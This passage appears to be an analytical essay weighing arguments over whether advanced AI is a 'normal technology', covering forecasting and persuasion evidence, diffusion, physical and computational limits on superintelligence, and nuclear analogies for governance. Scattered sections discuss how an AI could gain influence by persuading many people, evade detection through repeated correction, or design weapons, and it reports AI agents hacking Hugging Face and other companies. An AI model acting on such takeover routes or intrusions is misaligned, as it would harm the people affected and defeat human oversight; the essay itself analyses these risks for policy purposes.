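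There is some support for a ceiling. On some ForecastBench questions, entrants can see the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the test had clearly beaten that price by 11 August. One AI system and the combined superforecasters came closest, and both may be near the limit on those questions. However, a market price is hard to beat partly because it already includes what many bettors know.

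The forecasting prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with the best humans but has not clearly passed skilled teams. The reasoning behind it has held up less well, since Narayanan and Kapoor had expected speed to matter little in forecasting. Telling the Future describes speed as AI's main advantage, because AI can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week. It can, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question.

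Good AI forecasts can already earn money. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the AI forecasting firm Preseen turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck probably played a part. Another firm, FutureSearch, made 6 per cent on 100,000 dollars in about three months. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the start-up Mantic sells AI forecasts to a large American company and has worked for the British government. In all these cases, the money or influence went to the people who own or hire the AI.

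There is much less evidence on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that most tests ask people only to change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice, or to give a 20-pound bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. This is impressive for a model that was already two years old, but people who change their minds in a debate are not acting against their own interests.

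The same reply mentions several suicides linked to AI chatbots, including that of a 14-year-old. These deaths show that conversations with AI may contribute to terrible harm, but not that AI manipulates people better than a skilled human would. An experiment comparing the two would be unethical.

An AI might not need to be more persuasive than the best human persuader, because it can talk to so many people at once. If it spoke to 100 million people and persuaded only one in 10,000 to do something harmful, it would have 10,000 helpers. An AI with ordinary skill could therefore gain a great deal of influence even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasive skill is entirely correct.

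### From ability to effect

Even a system that outperforms everyone has no effect until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to widespread use into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

The last stage can take the longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much more once they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The need for safety also slows the process. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades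 because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave the example of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them, because AI would obviously do the job better within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggested that a job may be more than a set of tasks, and did not attribute the forecast growth to any known skill at which radiologists beat AI.

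Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, when the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many such uses are harmless, such as typing up dictated notes. In an American survey from 2024, about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and neither side's survey measures how often doctors followed the advice.

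Programming is a better test, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone and leave a record of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. According to an MIT Sloan article about their study, downloads did not rise to match.

A rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, helps to explain how this could happen. If coding is a share a of the work needed for a release, and AI makes coding s times faster, then releases speed up by a factor of

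1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

A rise of 180 per cent means s is 2.8, and a rise of 30 per cent means the whole expression equals 1.3. These values make a about 0.36, so coding makes up a little over a third of the work. If the rest did not change, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent. This is a rough illustration, since 180 per cent was the largest effect in the study and programmers may also use AI to make changes that no release needs.

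The study supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a very large increase in one ability had a much smaller effect on what reached the public. Under the formula, that effect could grow if AI took over more of the work, and AI could do some of the planning, testing and review that make up much of what remains. It could not as easily increase demand for software, which may be why downloads lagged.

These figures are also a poor guide to some dangers. Raising productivity across an economy requires millions of people to change how they work, but an agent needs access to only a few important systems to do serious harm. Alexander argues that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are expert at using AI and face little regulation, so the barriers that slow a hospital's adoption of AI hardly apply to them.

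People have also quickly given agents access to their personal affairs. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA. Fortune reports that OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

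Ten million is less than 3 per cent of the two countries' population, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly point out that people who set up an account may not use it. They note in their newsletter that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using its more advanced "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. Yet Narayanan had apparently treated personal assistants as a test of his own view. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* reports that he would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. The number of accounts does not show whether Muse meets that condition.

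The number casts doubt on their expectation that systems will have to prove themselves on minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones. Millions of people signed up for a new kind of agent within weeks of its launch, when it had almost no record. Most of them risked little more than their own money and privacy, and they can withdraw the agent's access if something goes wrong. A power company has far more to lose and many more rules to follow. But its employees have email accounts too, and an agent that can write from an employee's account has a way in that the company never approved.

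### If AI automates AI research

The strongest challenge to the normal-technology thesis is recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's idea that machines could design better machines. Alexander calls this his key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. He and his colleagues expect self-improvement of this kind between 2027 and 2035, and think the resulting systems could overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to remove regulations.

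In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI research was nowhere near this point. They argued that even if self-improvement came, it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie largely outside the systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now say they take self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

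The evidence on how close AI is to automating AI research is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports an assessment by METR that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. These findings can both be true, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that a computer can check, whereas deciding which research question is worth asking has no such answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on the two kinds of work. If they are right, AI could greatly speed up research but still depend on people to choose the research direction.

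Kapoor and colleagues are open to removing some obstacles. If AI discovered new drugs much faster, clinical trials would still take years, and they want to find out whether trials could safely become quicker. This is sensible, since people die waiting for new drugs. Some of the limits on AI's effects are therefore matters of policy, and governments and companies will have strong reasons to loosen them as AI's benefits grow.

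Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to sceptics like them, observes that the sceptics' strongest arguments concern how fast and how far AI will change the world, not the direction of the change. Slow diffusion would leave more time for trial and error, but it would not by itself stop power from passing to AI systems, because people can become dependent on a technology gradually. Electricity took decades to transform factories, and by then their owners could not easily have gone back to steam.

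## Physical limits on what an intelligent machine could do

Physical limits that nobody can change, such as the speed of light, might restrain a superintelligence even if every human institution failed to. Those institutions could loosen their restraints, since people can shorten a drug trial or relax a company's rules, and they may want to as AI becomes more useful.

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the physicist Dan Roberts argues that extreme scenarios come from confusing what is logically possible with what is physically possible. Anything that can be described without contradiction is logically possible. One of his examples is an AI that simulates a person so accurately that the person cannot tell whether they are the original or the copy, and then tortures the copy to make the original obey. People arrive at ideas like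 this by imagining an AI with unlimited computing power, but AI runs on chips, which cost money, take up space, use electricity and give off heat.

### From money to black holes

The first limit Roberts considers is money. When he wrote, a computer that could train a leading model cost about 100 million dollars. If the next one cost a billion and each later generation cost ten times as much as the one before, companies could afford two or three more. After about five, a single computer would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year, roughly 100 trillion dollars. The limit on what companies can afford rises as they grow. Roberts gives Apple as the most valuable company, at about 3 trillion dollars, but the chipmaker Nvidia has since reached nearly 5 trillion, according to TechSpot.

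Roberts's second bound is the size of a transistor, the switch from which chips are built. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since 1965, mostly by making them smaller. Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink by only another factor of four before the random jostling of atoms in a hot chip starts to cause errors.

Electrical power also limits what an intelligent machine could do. A server with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, draws about 10 kilowatts. A million of these servers would draw 10 gigawatts before cooling, about as much as New York City needs at its summer peak.

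A bigger computer also has to send its signals further. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the clock in Nvidia's H100 chip. A signal therefore needs at least 6,000 ticks to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. This delay need not be crippling, because brains work with much slower signals. The fastest nerve impulses travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time a signal in an optical fibre covers some 300 kilometres.

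The last of Roberts's bounds is gravity. A mass M becomes a black hole if it fits inside a sphere of radius

r = 2GM ÷ c²

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. Doubling the number of servers in a pile doubles M, and so doubles r, but the pile itself becomes only about 26 per cent wider, because its width grows with the cube root of its volume. If the pile keeps growing, r must eventually overtake it. For servers that weigh 130 kilograms and fill 0.15 cubic metres, this happens at roughly 10³⁷ GPUs.

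That many GPUs would weigh about 80 million times as much as the Sun. The Earth has enough mass to make only about 4 × 10²³ of them. Roberts knows how remote this is, and asks whether any of the godlike powers on his list would be out of reach with 10³⁶ GPUs but possible with 10³⁷. He concludes that physical limits probably matter to someone who imagines AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to someone who thinks of it as a new technology, even an incredibly transformative one.

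This concession removes most of the support a sceptic would want from the essay. The limits that could apply within a few years, money and electricity, depend largely on what people are willing to pay for. The limit that no engineer could get round applies only at a scale nobody will reach. Roberts argues well against the claim that self-improvement could continue for ever, but a machine could be extremely dangerous long before it had to stop improving.

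### How much room is left for better computers

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Suppose that a memory cell might hold either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the cell is more orderly than before. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else, and it appears as heat. The minimum is

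E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees on this scale, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Chips in 2026 use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre with its Vera Rubin chips at 7 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second, which works out to 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that each operation has to erase about ten bits, which puts the minimum at about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The Vera Rubin chips use about five million times that much.

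Conventional chips will never reach Landauer's limit, because a transistor working at that limit would make far too many errors and chips also spend energy charging the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues allowed for both and estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, though their uncertainty covers several powers of ten. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) leaves much less room for improvement, putting conventional chips within a factor of about ten of their limit. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes an experiment in which the type of memory used in ordinary computers failed to reach Landauer's limit even when the researchers erased bits extremely slowly.

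However, Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which kept enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but it would need a very different design from today's chips.

At the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the remaining room for improvement would last about 16 years if it is 200-fold and about 46 years if it is five-million-fold. If Sandia is right, conventional chips have only about seven years of progress left at that pace.

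The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is a more useful comparison than Landauer's limit because it already works. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates in *More than MACs* that it performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per joule, counting each signal that passes between two neurons as one operation. That is between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, so the Vera Rubin chips are already within the brain's range. The comparison is crude, since a signal between neurons is more complicated than a multiplication. The brain also uses far less energy to learn. In 25 years a whole human body uses about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

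A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Nobody knows how to build a machine that thinks as well as a person on 20 watts, but physical law allows one, and if it were built, a single data centre could run millions of them. This possibility matters more to the argument about danger than the distance to Landauer's limit, because it does not require any machine to be better than a brain.

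Forethought suggests that better software could also make training about a trillion times more efficient. A person learns using about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime, and Forethought assumed that a coming model would need 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. It then multiplied this by between 10,000 and 10 billion, arguing that evolution did not find the best possible learning method and that people spend little of their lives studying. The first factor comes from a reasonable comparison, but the second is closer to a guess, and Forethought itself describes the whole estimate as a rough research note.

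### Why some things cannot be predicted

More computing power does not always produce a better answer. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, shows this with a simplified pinball table. Three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces perfectly.

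Suppose that a player's aim is off by a tiny distance d. The ball then strikes the curved bumper at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least d/R, and bouncing doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next bumper, the error has grown to at least

2L/R × d = (2 × 5 ÷ 2) × d = 5d

Every bounce multiplies the error by five or more. If the first error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is

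5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.024 metres

or 2.4 centimetres, which is enough to miss a bumper altogether. Nobody can aim much more precisely than this, however clever they are, because quantum mechanics makes the speed of the ball less certain as its position becomes more certain.

The arithmetic also shows that large gains in precision let a player plan only a few more bounces. A player who could aim to within a millionth of a metre could plan about six bounces, and one who could aim ten thousand times more precisely could plan about twelve.

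Systems in which small errors grow like this are called chaotic, and the weather is the usual example. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days, though we can still predict that July will be warmer than January. Some brain activity is chaotic too, with errors that typically grow within a second. If that is right, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop behaving like the original, which weakens the simulated-hostage scenario in Roberts's list. Chaos also rules out stories in which an AI makes one remark to its guard that sets off a long chain of events ending with the AI in control of the world.

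Ordinary manipulation does not depend on any of this, because someone who approaches enough people need not know which of them will respond.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further and argue that people with the help of narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks this stronger conclusion is probably wrong, because chief executives may need charisma as much as intelligence, and many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable.

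### Control without prediction

Some people are much better at pinball than others, which is puzzling if the game is so unpredictable. Heninger explains that experts avoid the bumpers. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them.

Commenters on LessWrong objected to Heninger's argument in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. They said he had proved that nobody can predict the ball's path among the bumpers, but a player wants points, and one of them had heard of professionals who keep a ball in play for days. Someone who needed a high score could also open the machine and change the display. In other chaotic systems, quick corrections can replace long forecasts. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast and fairly simple controllers hold it in place by correcting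 small errors before they grow.

The commenters are right that Heninger's calculation does not limit what a player can achieve, but their own examples show that control requires constant measurement and correction. The fusion controller, for instance, fails as soon as it loses contact with the gas. Chaos therefore makes a long plan much harder to carry out unattended, but it does little to hinder a planner who can keep watching and correcting. An AI that had to intervene repeatedly would give people more chances to notice it, though noticing would help only while they could still stop it.

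### Why calculation cannot replace the laboratory

A system can defeat calculation without being chaotic. Physicists have known since 1926 which equation governs the electrons in a material, and in principle it determines almost everything about how the material behaves. Solving it exactly means keeping track of every possible combination of positions for all the electrons. If a computer divides space into only ten points in each of three directions, one electron has 10³ possible positions, and N electrons have

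10³ᴺ

combinations. The smallest unit of table salt, one atom of sodium and one of chlorine, has 28 electrons. That gives 10⁸⁴ combinations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No computer could even store the answer.

Chemists use approximations instead, and these are accurate enough to be very useful. The running time of the faster ones grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so if 100 electrons take a minute, 10,000 take about two years. A more accurate method, whose running time grows with the fourth power and which takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, would need 19,000 years for 10,000. Large quantum computers might do some of these calculations much faster. For now, someone who wants to know exactly what a new molecule does in a living cell usually has to make it and test it.

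AI can learn shortcuts that people have missed. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, without simulating every atom. Many scientists would previously have called protein folding too hard to compute, which is a reason to be cautious about declaring other problems in biology out of reach. But AlphaFold learned from around 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined experimentally over half a century. Where nobody has collected comparable data, an AI would have to start by collecting it.

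### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of what AI can do without a laboratory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by the models OpenAI sells. The same model had already solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

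Six weeks later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that in 2014 Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing material to do it. The actual proof needed nowhere near that much computing, so physical limits were irrelevant in this case. People are evidently poor judges of how much computing a hard problem requires.

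The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that independent experts certified it within a day, although no human yet fully understands it. When checking is fast, a failed attempt wastes little time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model solved roughly one in eleven. The other attempts used only some computing time. If each attempt had been a month-long laboratory experiment, the 4,000 attempts would have kept one laboratory busy for 333 years.

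Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A LessWrong commenter points out that people can already design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models' ability to prove theorems does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that they might struggle to plan a wedding.

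Mathematics can still reduce the computation that other work requires. One of OpenAI's results lowers the amount of computation theoretically needed to multiply large matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of what AI chips do. Mowshowitz quotes an assessment that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

### How far the need for experiments restrains the danger

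Much of the year spent developing a vaccine goes to checking that it is safe. Someone developing a weapon would skip those checks but would still need to know whether the weapon worked. Another LessWrong commenter doubts that an AI could design, by calculation alone, a virus that would kill everyone. A virus that kills quickly tends to run out of people to infect, and one with a built-in delay would tend to lose the delay as it evolved, because the delay doesn't help it spread. Solving both problems would probably take many experiments.

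An AI could reduce the number of experiments needed. It would begin with all published experimental results, and it could use rough simulations to cut a million candidates down to the hundred most worth making. It could also run independent experiments side by side. A thousand week-long experiments take one laboratory 19 years if it runs them one at a time, but a hundred laboratories could finish them in ten weeks. However, intelligence can't make cells grow faster, so if each of 50 week-long experiments depends on the result of the one before, they take 50 weeks however many laboratories there are.

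Some dangers would require little or no new science. Chemists already know how to make the greenhouse gases that RAND considered a true extinction threat, although making enough of them would take years. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face needs only computers, and an attacker can test it quickly. Developing a new pathogen requires slow work with living things, but nobody has to manufacture it in bulk because it copies itself as it spreads.

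The need for experiments therefore delays the development of some weapons but causes almost no delay for others. It also gives people a chance to detect a weapon before it is ready, because laboratories need premises, supplies and, for now, staff. Detection helps only if someone acts on it. Late in 1994, Japanese police found traces left by the nerve agent sarin in soil near Aum Shinrikyo's compound, but the cult still released sarin on the Tokyo subway the following March.

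## Where the comparison with nuclear technology holds and where it fails

A government that wants nuclear weapons finds it harder to hide its preparations than Aum Shinrikyo did, because it needs reactors or enrichment plants. IAEA inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons to check that nobody is diverting material to military use. People who want an IAEA for AI hope inspectors could watch data centres in a similar way. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejects the idea because the two technologies are so different.

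| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, in very large numbers for training |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the file can copy a finished model |
| Visibility to inspectors | Large plants and radioactive material | Large data centres, but no outward sign of what they are computing |
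| Peaceful uses | Few, mainly electricity and medicine | Almost any work that involves information |
| Who decides on use | A few heads of government | Companies, governments and millions of users |
| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation restrains states | Might restrain states, but not obviously an AI system |
| Acting by itself | Does nothing until someone sets it off | Can choose its own steps towards a goal |

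### What defenders of the comparison mean by it

Few people who compare AI with nuclear weapons would dispute this table. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) says the resemblance lies in "consequences rather than physics". Both technologies could fail in ways that are global and irreversible. Asteroids and epidemics also work very differently, but a government could still sensibly prepare for both.

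This defence assumes that AI could do permanent harm on such a scale, which is the point in dispute. The bombing of Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb does to a city, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. The comparison is therefore not evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may help people who already accept the danger decide what to do.

The comparison also depends on which nuclear danger people have in mind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* suggests that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, because its harms spread through uncertain chains of disruption. That analogy fits the gradual catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes, but not a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

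Nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies, many of which use that history to describe rivalry between states, to learn from past failures, or to show that governments have seriously considered radical proposals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals would also distrust an AI agreement that made one country's lead permanent.

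This lesson is about how governments treat one another, so it applies to software as well as uranium. The philosopher Toby Ord draws another lesson from the Soviet spies who got past the security at Los Alamos. He infers that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a breakthrough secret while they make it safe. Hatz also reports other scholars' warning that nuclear history is a single case, so some of its lessons may reflect luck.

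### Whether chips are the new plutonium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium or enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes how one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz summarises, argue that this concentration makes chips easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy.

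The likeness weakens once someone has trained a model. A hundred bombs need about a hundred times as much plutonium as one, but a model is a file. Suppose that it contains a trillion numbers of one byte each, or 8 × 10¹² bits. An internet connection that carries a billion bits a second could copy it in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. A single server with eight large chips could then run it, though serving millions of users would take many more. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent to the release of a trained model, and that such releases could undermine controls on hardware.

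Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a model, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. If the number of chips fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take only about 400 after five years. Inspectors who watched the largest data centres might catch the first attempt to build a dangerous system, but they would probably miss later ones.

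Inspectors can also learn less from a chip than from a sample of uranium. Uranium is radioactive, which helps them find it, and its enrichment level indicates whether it is suitable for a reactor or a bomb. A chip has no comparable properties, so inspectors can count chips to estimate how much computing a country could do, but not to determine what it is computing.

Baker (2023), another study in Hatz's review, argues more hopefully that checks on AI could become about as manageable as those in past nuclear treaties if governments focused on hardware and developed the technical methods early enough. Nobody has yet shown that such checks would work between rival powers.

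Existing controls on chips have not stopped smuggling. AI Frontiers cites reports that Nvidia's chips have been smuggled into China on a large scale, and expects Chinese companies to learn to make comparable ones eventually. It concludes that export controls delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it. A delay of a few years could be very valuable if developers used it to make AI safer, but it would be far shorter than the eighty years for which plutonium has been hard to get.

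### The dispute over non-proliferation

AI Frontiers describes the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get, and according to AI Frontiers, AI has no such ingredient. It also argues that nuclear weapons change a country's position all at once, because even a crude bomb forces other countries to treat its owner differently. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so there is no single threshold to stop countries from crossing.

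AI is also much harder to give up. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero add that a power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium, but AI offers no similar way to separate peaceful uses from harmful ones. A system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. AI Frontiers recommends building instead on bodies that already manage widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

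The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks critics of the comparison make the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology look too clear. She points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ended. States negotiated the rules over a long period and chose the ones they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. Some leading figures of the early nuclear age doubted that anyone could stop the weapons from spreading.

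Predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons proved too pessimistic. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might acquire them by 1973, but only China and probably Israel had done so by then. This is a reason to be wary of claims that AI cannot be controlled, though nuclear weapons require a material that is much easier to guard.

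Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that restricting AI to a few developers could make the world less safe. If everyone depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect everyone, just as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer defences where attacks would do damage, such as better email filters against fraud and closer screening of orders for biological materials. They also want defenders to have powerful AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

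Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their proposal to encourage open model releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. The choice of policy therefore depends on what kind of AI people expect. If AI's dangers grow gradually and remain correctable, non-proliferation would have serious drawbacks and achieve little. If a single system could do irreversible harm, limiting who can build one would make sense even if the limit lasted only a few years. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

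### Nuclear weapons or the industrial revolution

The comparison people choose also affects who they think should control AI. Early in 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson said that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have good reason to destroy the company.

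The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, replied that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed the whole economy. Thompson's reasoning would have let governments seize any factory they liked during the industrial revolution. Industry did produce aerial bombing, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons, but free societies regulated those weapons and left most factories in private hands. Patel would likewise ban specific harmful uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and government mass surveillance.

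Patel fears that a law against a vague term like "catastrophic risk" would give an aspiring despot power over any model he disliked. The government might call a model dangerous because it criticised a tariff or refused to help spy on citizens. This is a serious drawback of treating AI like a nuclear weapon, and it would remain even if AI were just as dangerous.

Patel's historical example supports his argument less than it seems to, because governments controlled nuclear weapons by restricting materials as well as banning uses. A ban on use works best when the authorities can punish offenders and deter others, which they could not do after an act that ended civilisation. Patel partly accepts this. He expects many companies to have similar abilities, but says that if only one organisation could build systems capable of taking over the world, it should not be a private company.

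AI could resemble nuclear technology in some ways and the industrial revolution in others. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has made both comparisons in the same sentence, writing that AI would reshape policy as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics and as the industrial revolution reshaped economic and social life.

Control over AI is spread more widely than control over nuclear weapons. Only a few leaders can order a nuclear attack, and coded locks called permissive action links help prevent anyone else from using the weapons. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Developers can put safeguards on a model too, but anyone with the model's files can often remove them cheaply with extra training. LaRoche and Panda conclude in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder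 than creating international frameworks.

### Nuclear power as a comparison for accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. They leave out military AI and consider useful products that go wrong. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race to build unsafe power stations, because a country that neglected safety would mostly harm its own people. Public opposition then held the industry back in many countries. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no clear reason why governments would compete by allowing careless use of AI.

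The comparison with nuclear technology works well for a hospital program or a delivery robot, whose failures harm people nearby. The 1986 Chernobyl accident spread fallout across Europe, but the area around the plant suffered most. The comparison is weaker for software that runs everywhere or can reach other people's computers, because developers have less reason to prevent accidents that harm strangers. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, and Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* reports that they hacked several others.

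Nuclear power also offers a model for regulation. Hatz describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which an AI developer would have to show that certain risks were below a set threshold, much as nuclear operators do. Other researchers have looked at nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance. These rules could be useful whether or not AI threatens human existence. But nuclear operators can show that a reactor is safe partly because engineers understand what happens inside it, and AI developers understand their models much less well.

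### Deterrence and weapons that choose

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) have proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hatz also reviews. Rival powers would be able to attack each other's critical AI infrastructure, so neither would dare to seek dominance by building a superintelligence alone.

Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a country for using a weapon, whereas deterrence over superintelligence would threaten to stop a country from finishing one. A government would have to decide when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but the decisive step towards a superintelligence might be a new training method that outsiders never saw. The government could therefore start a needless war by attacking too early, or wait until the rival had already succeeded.

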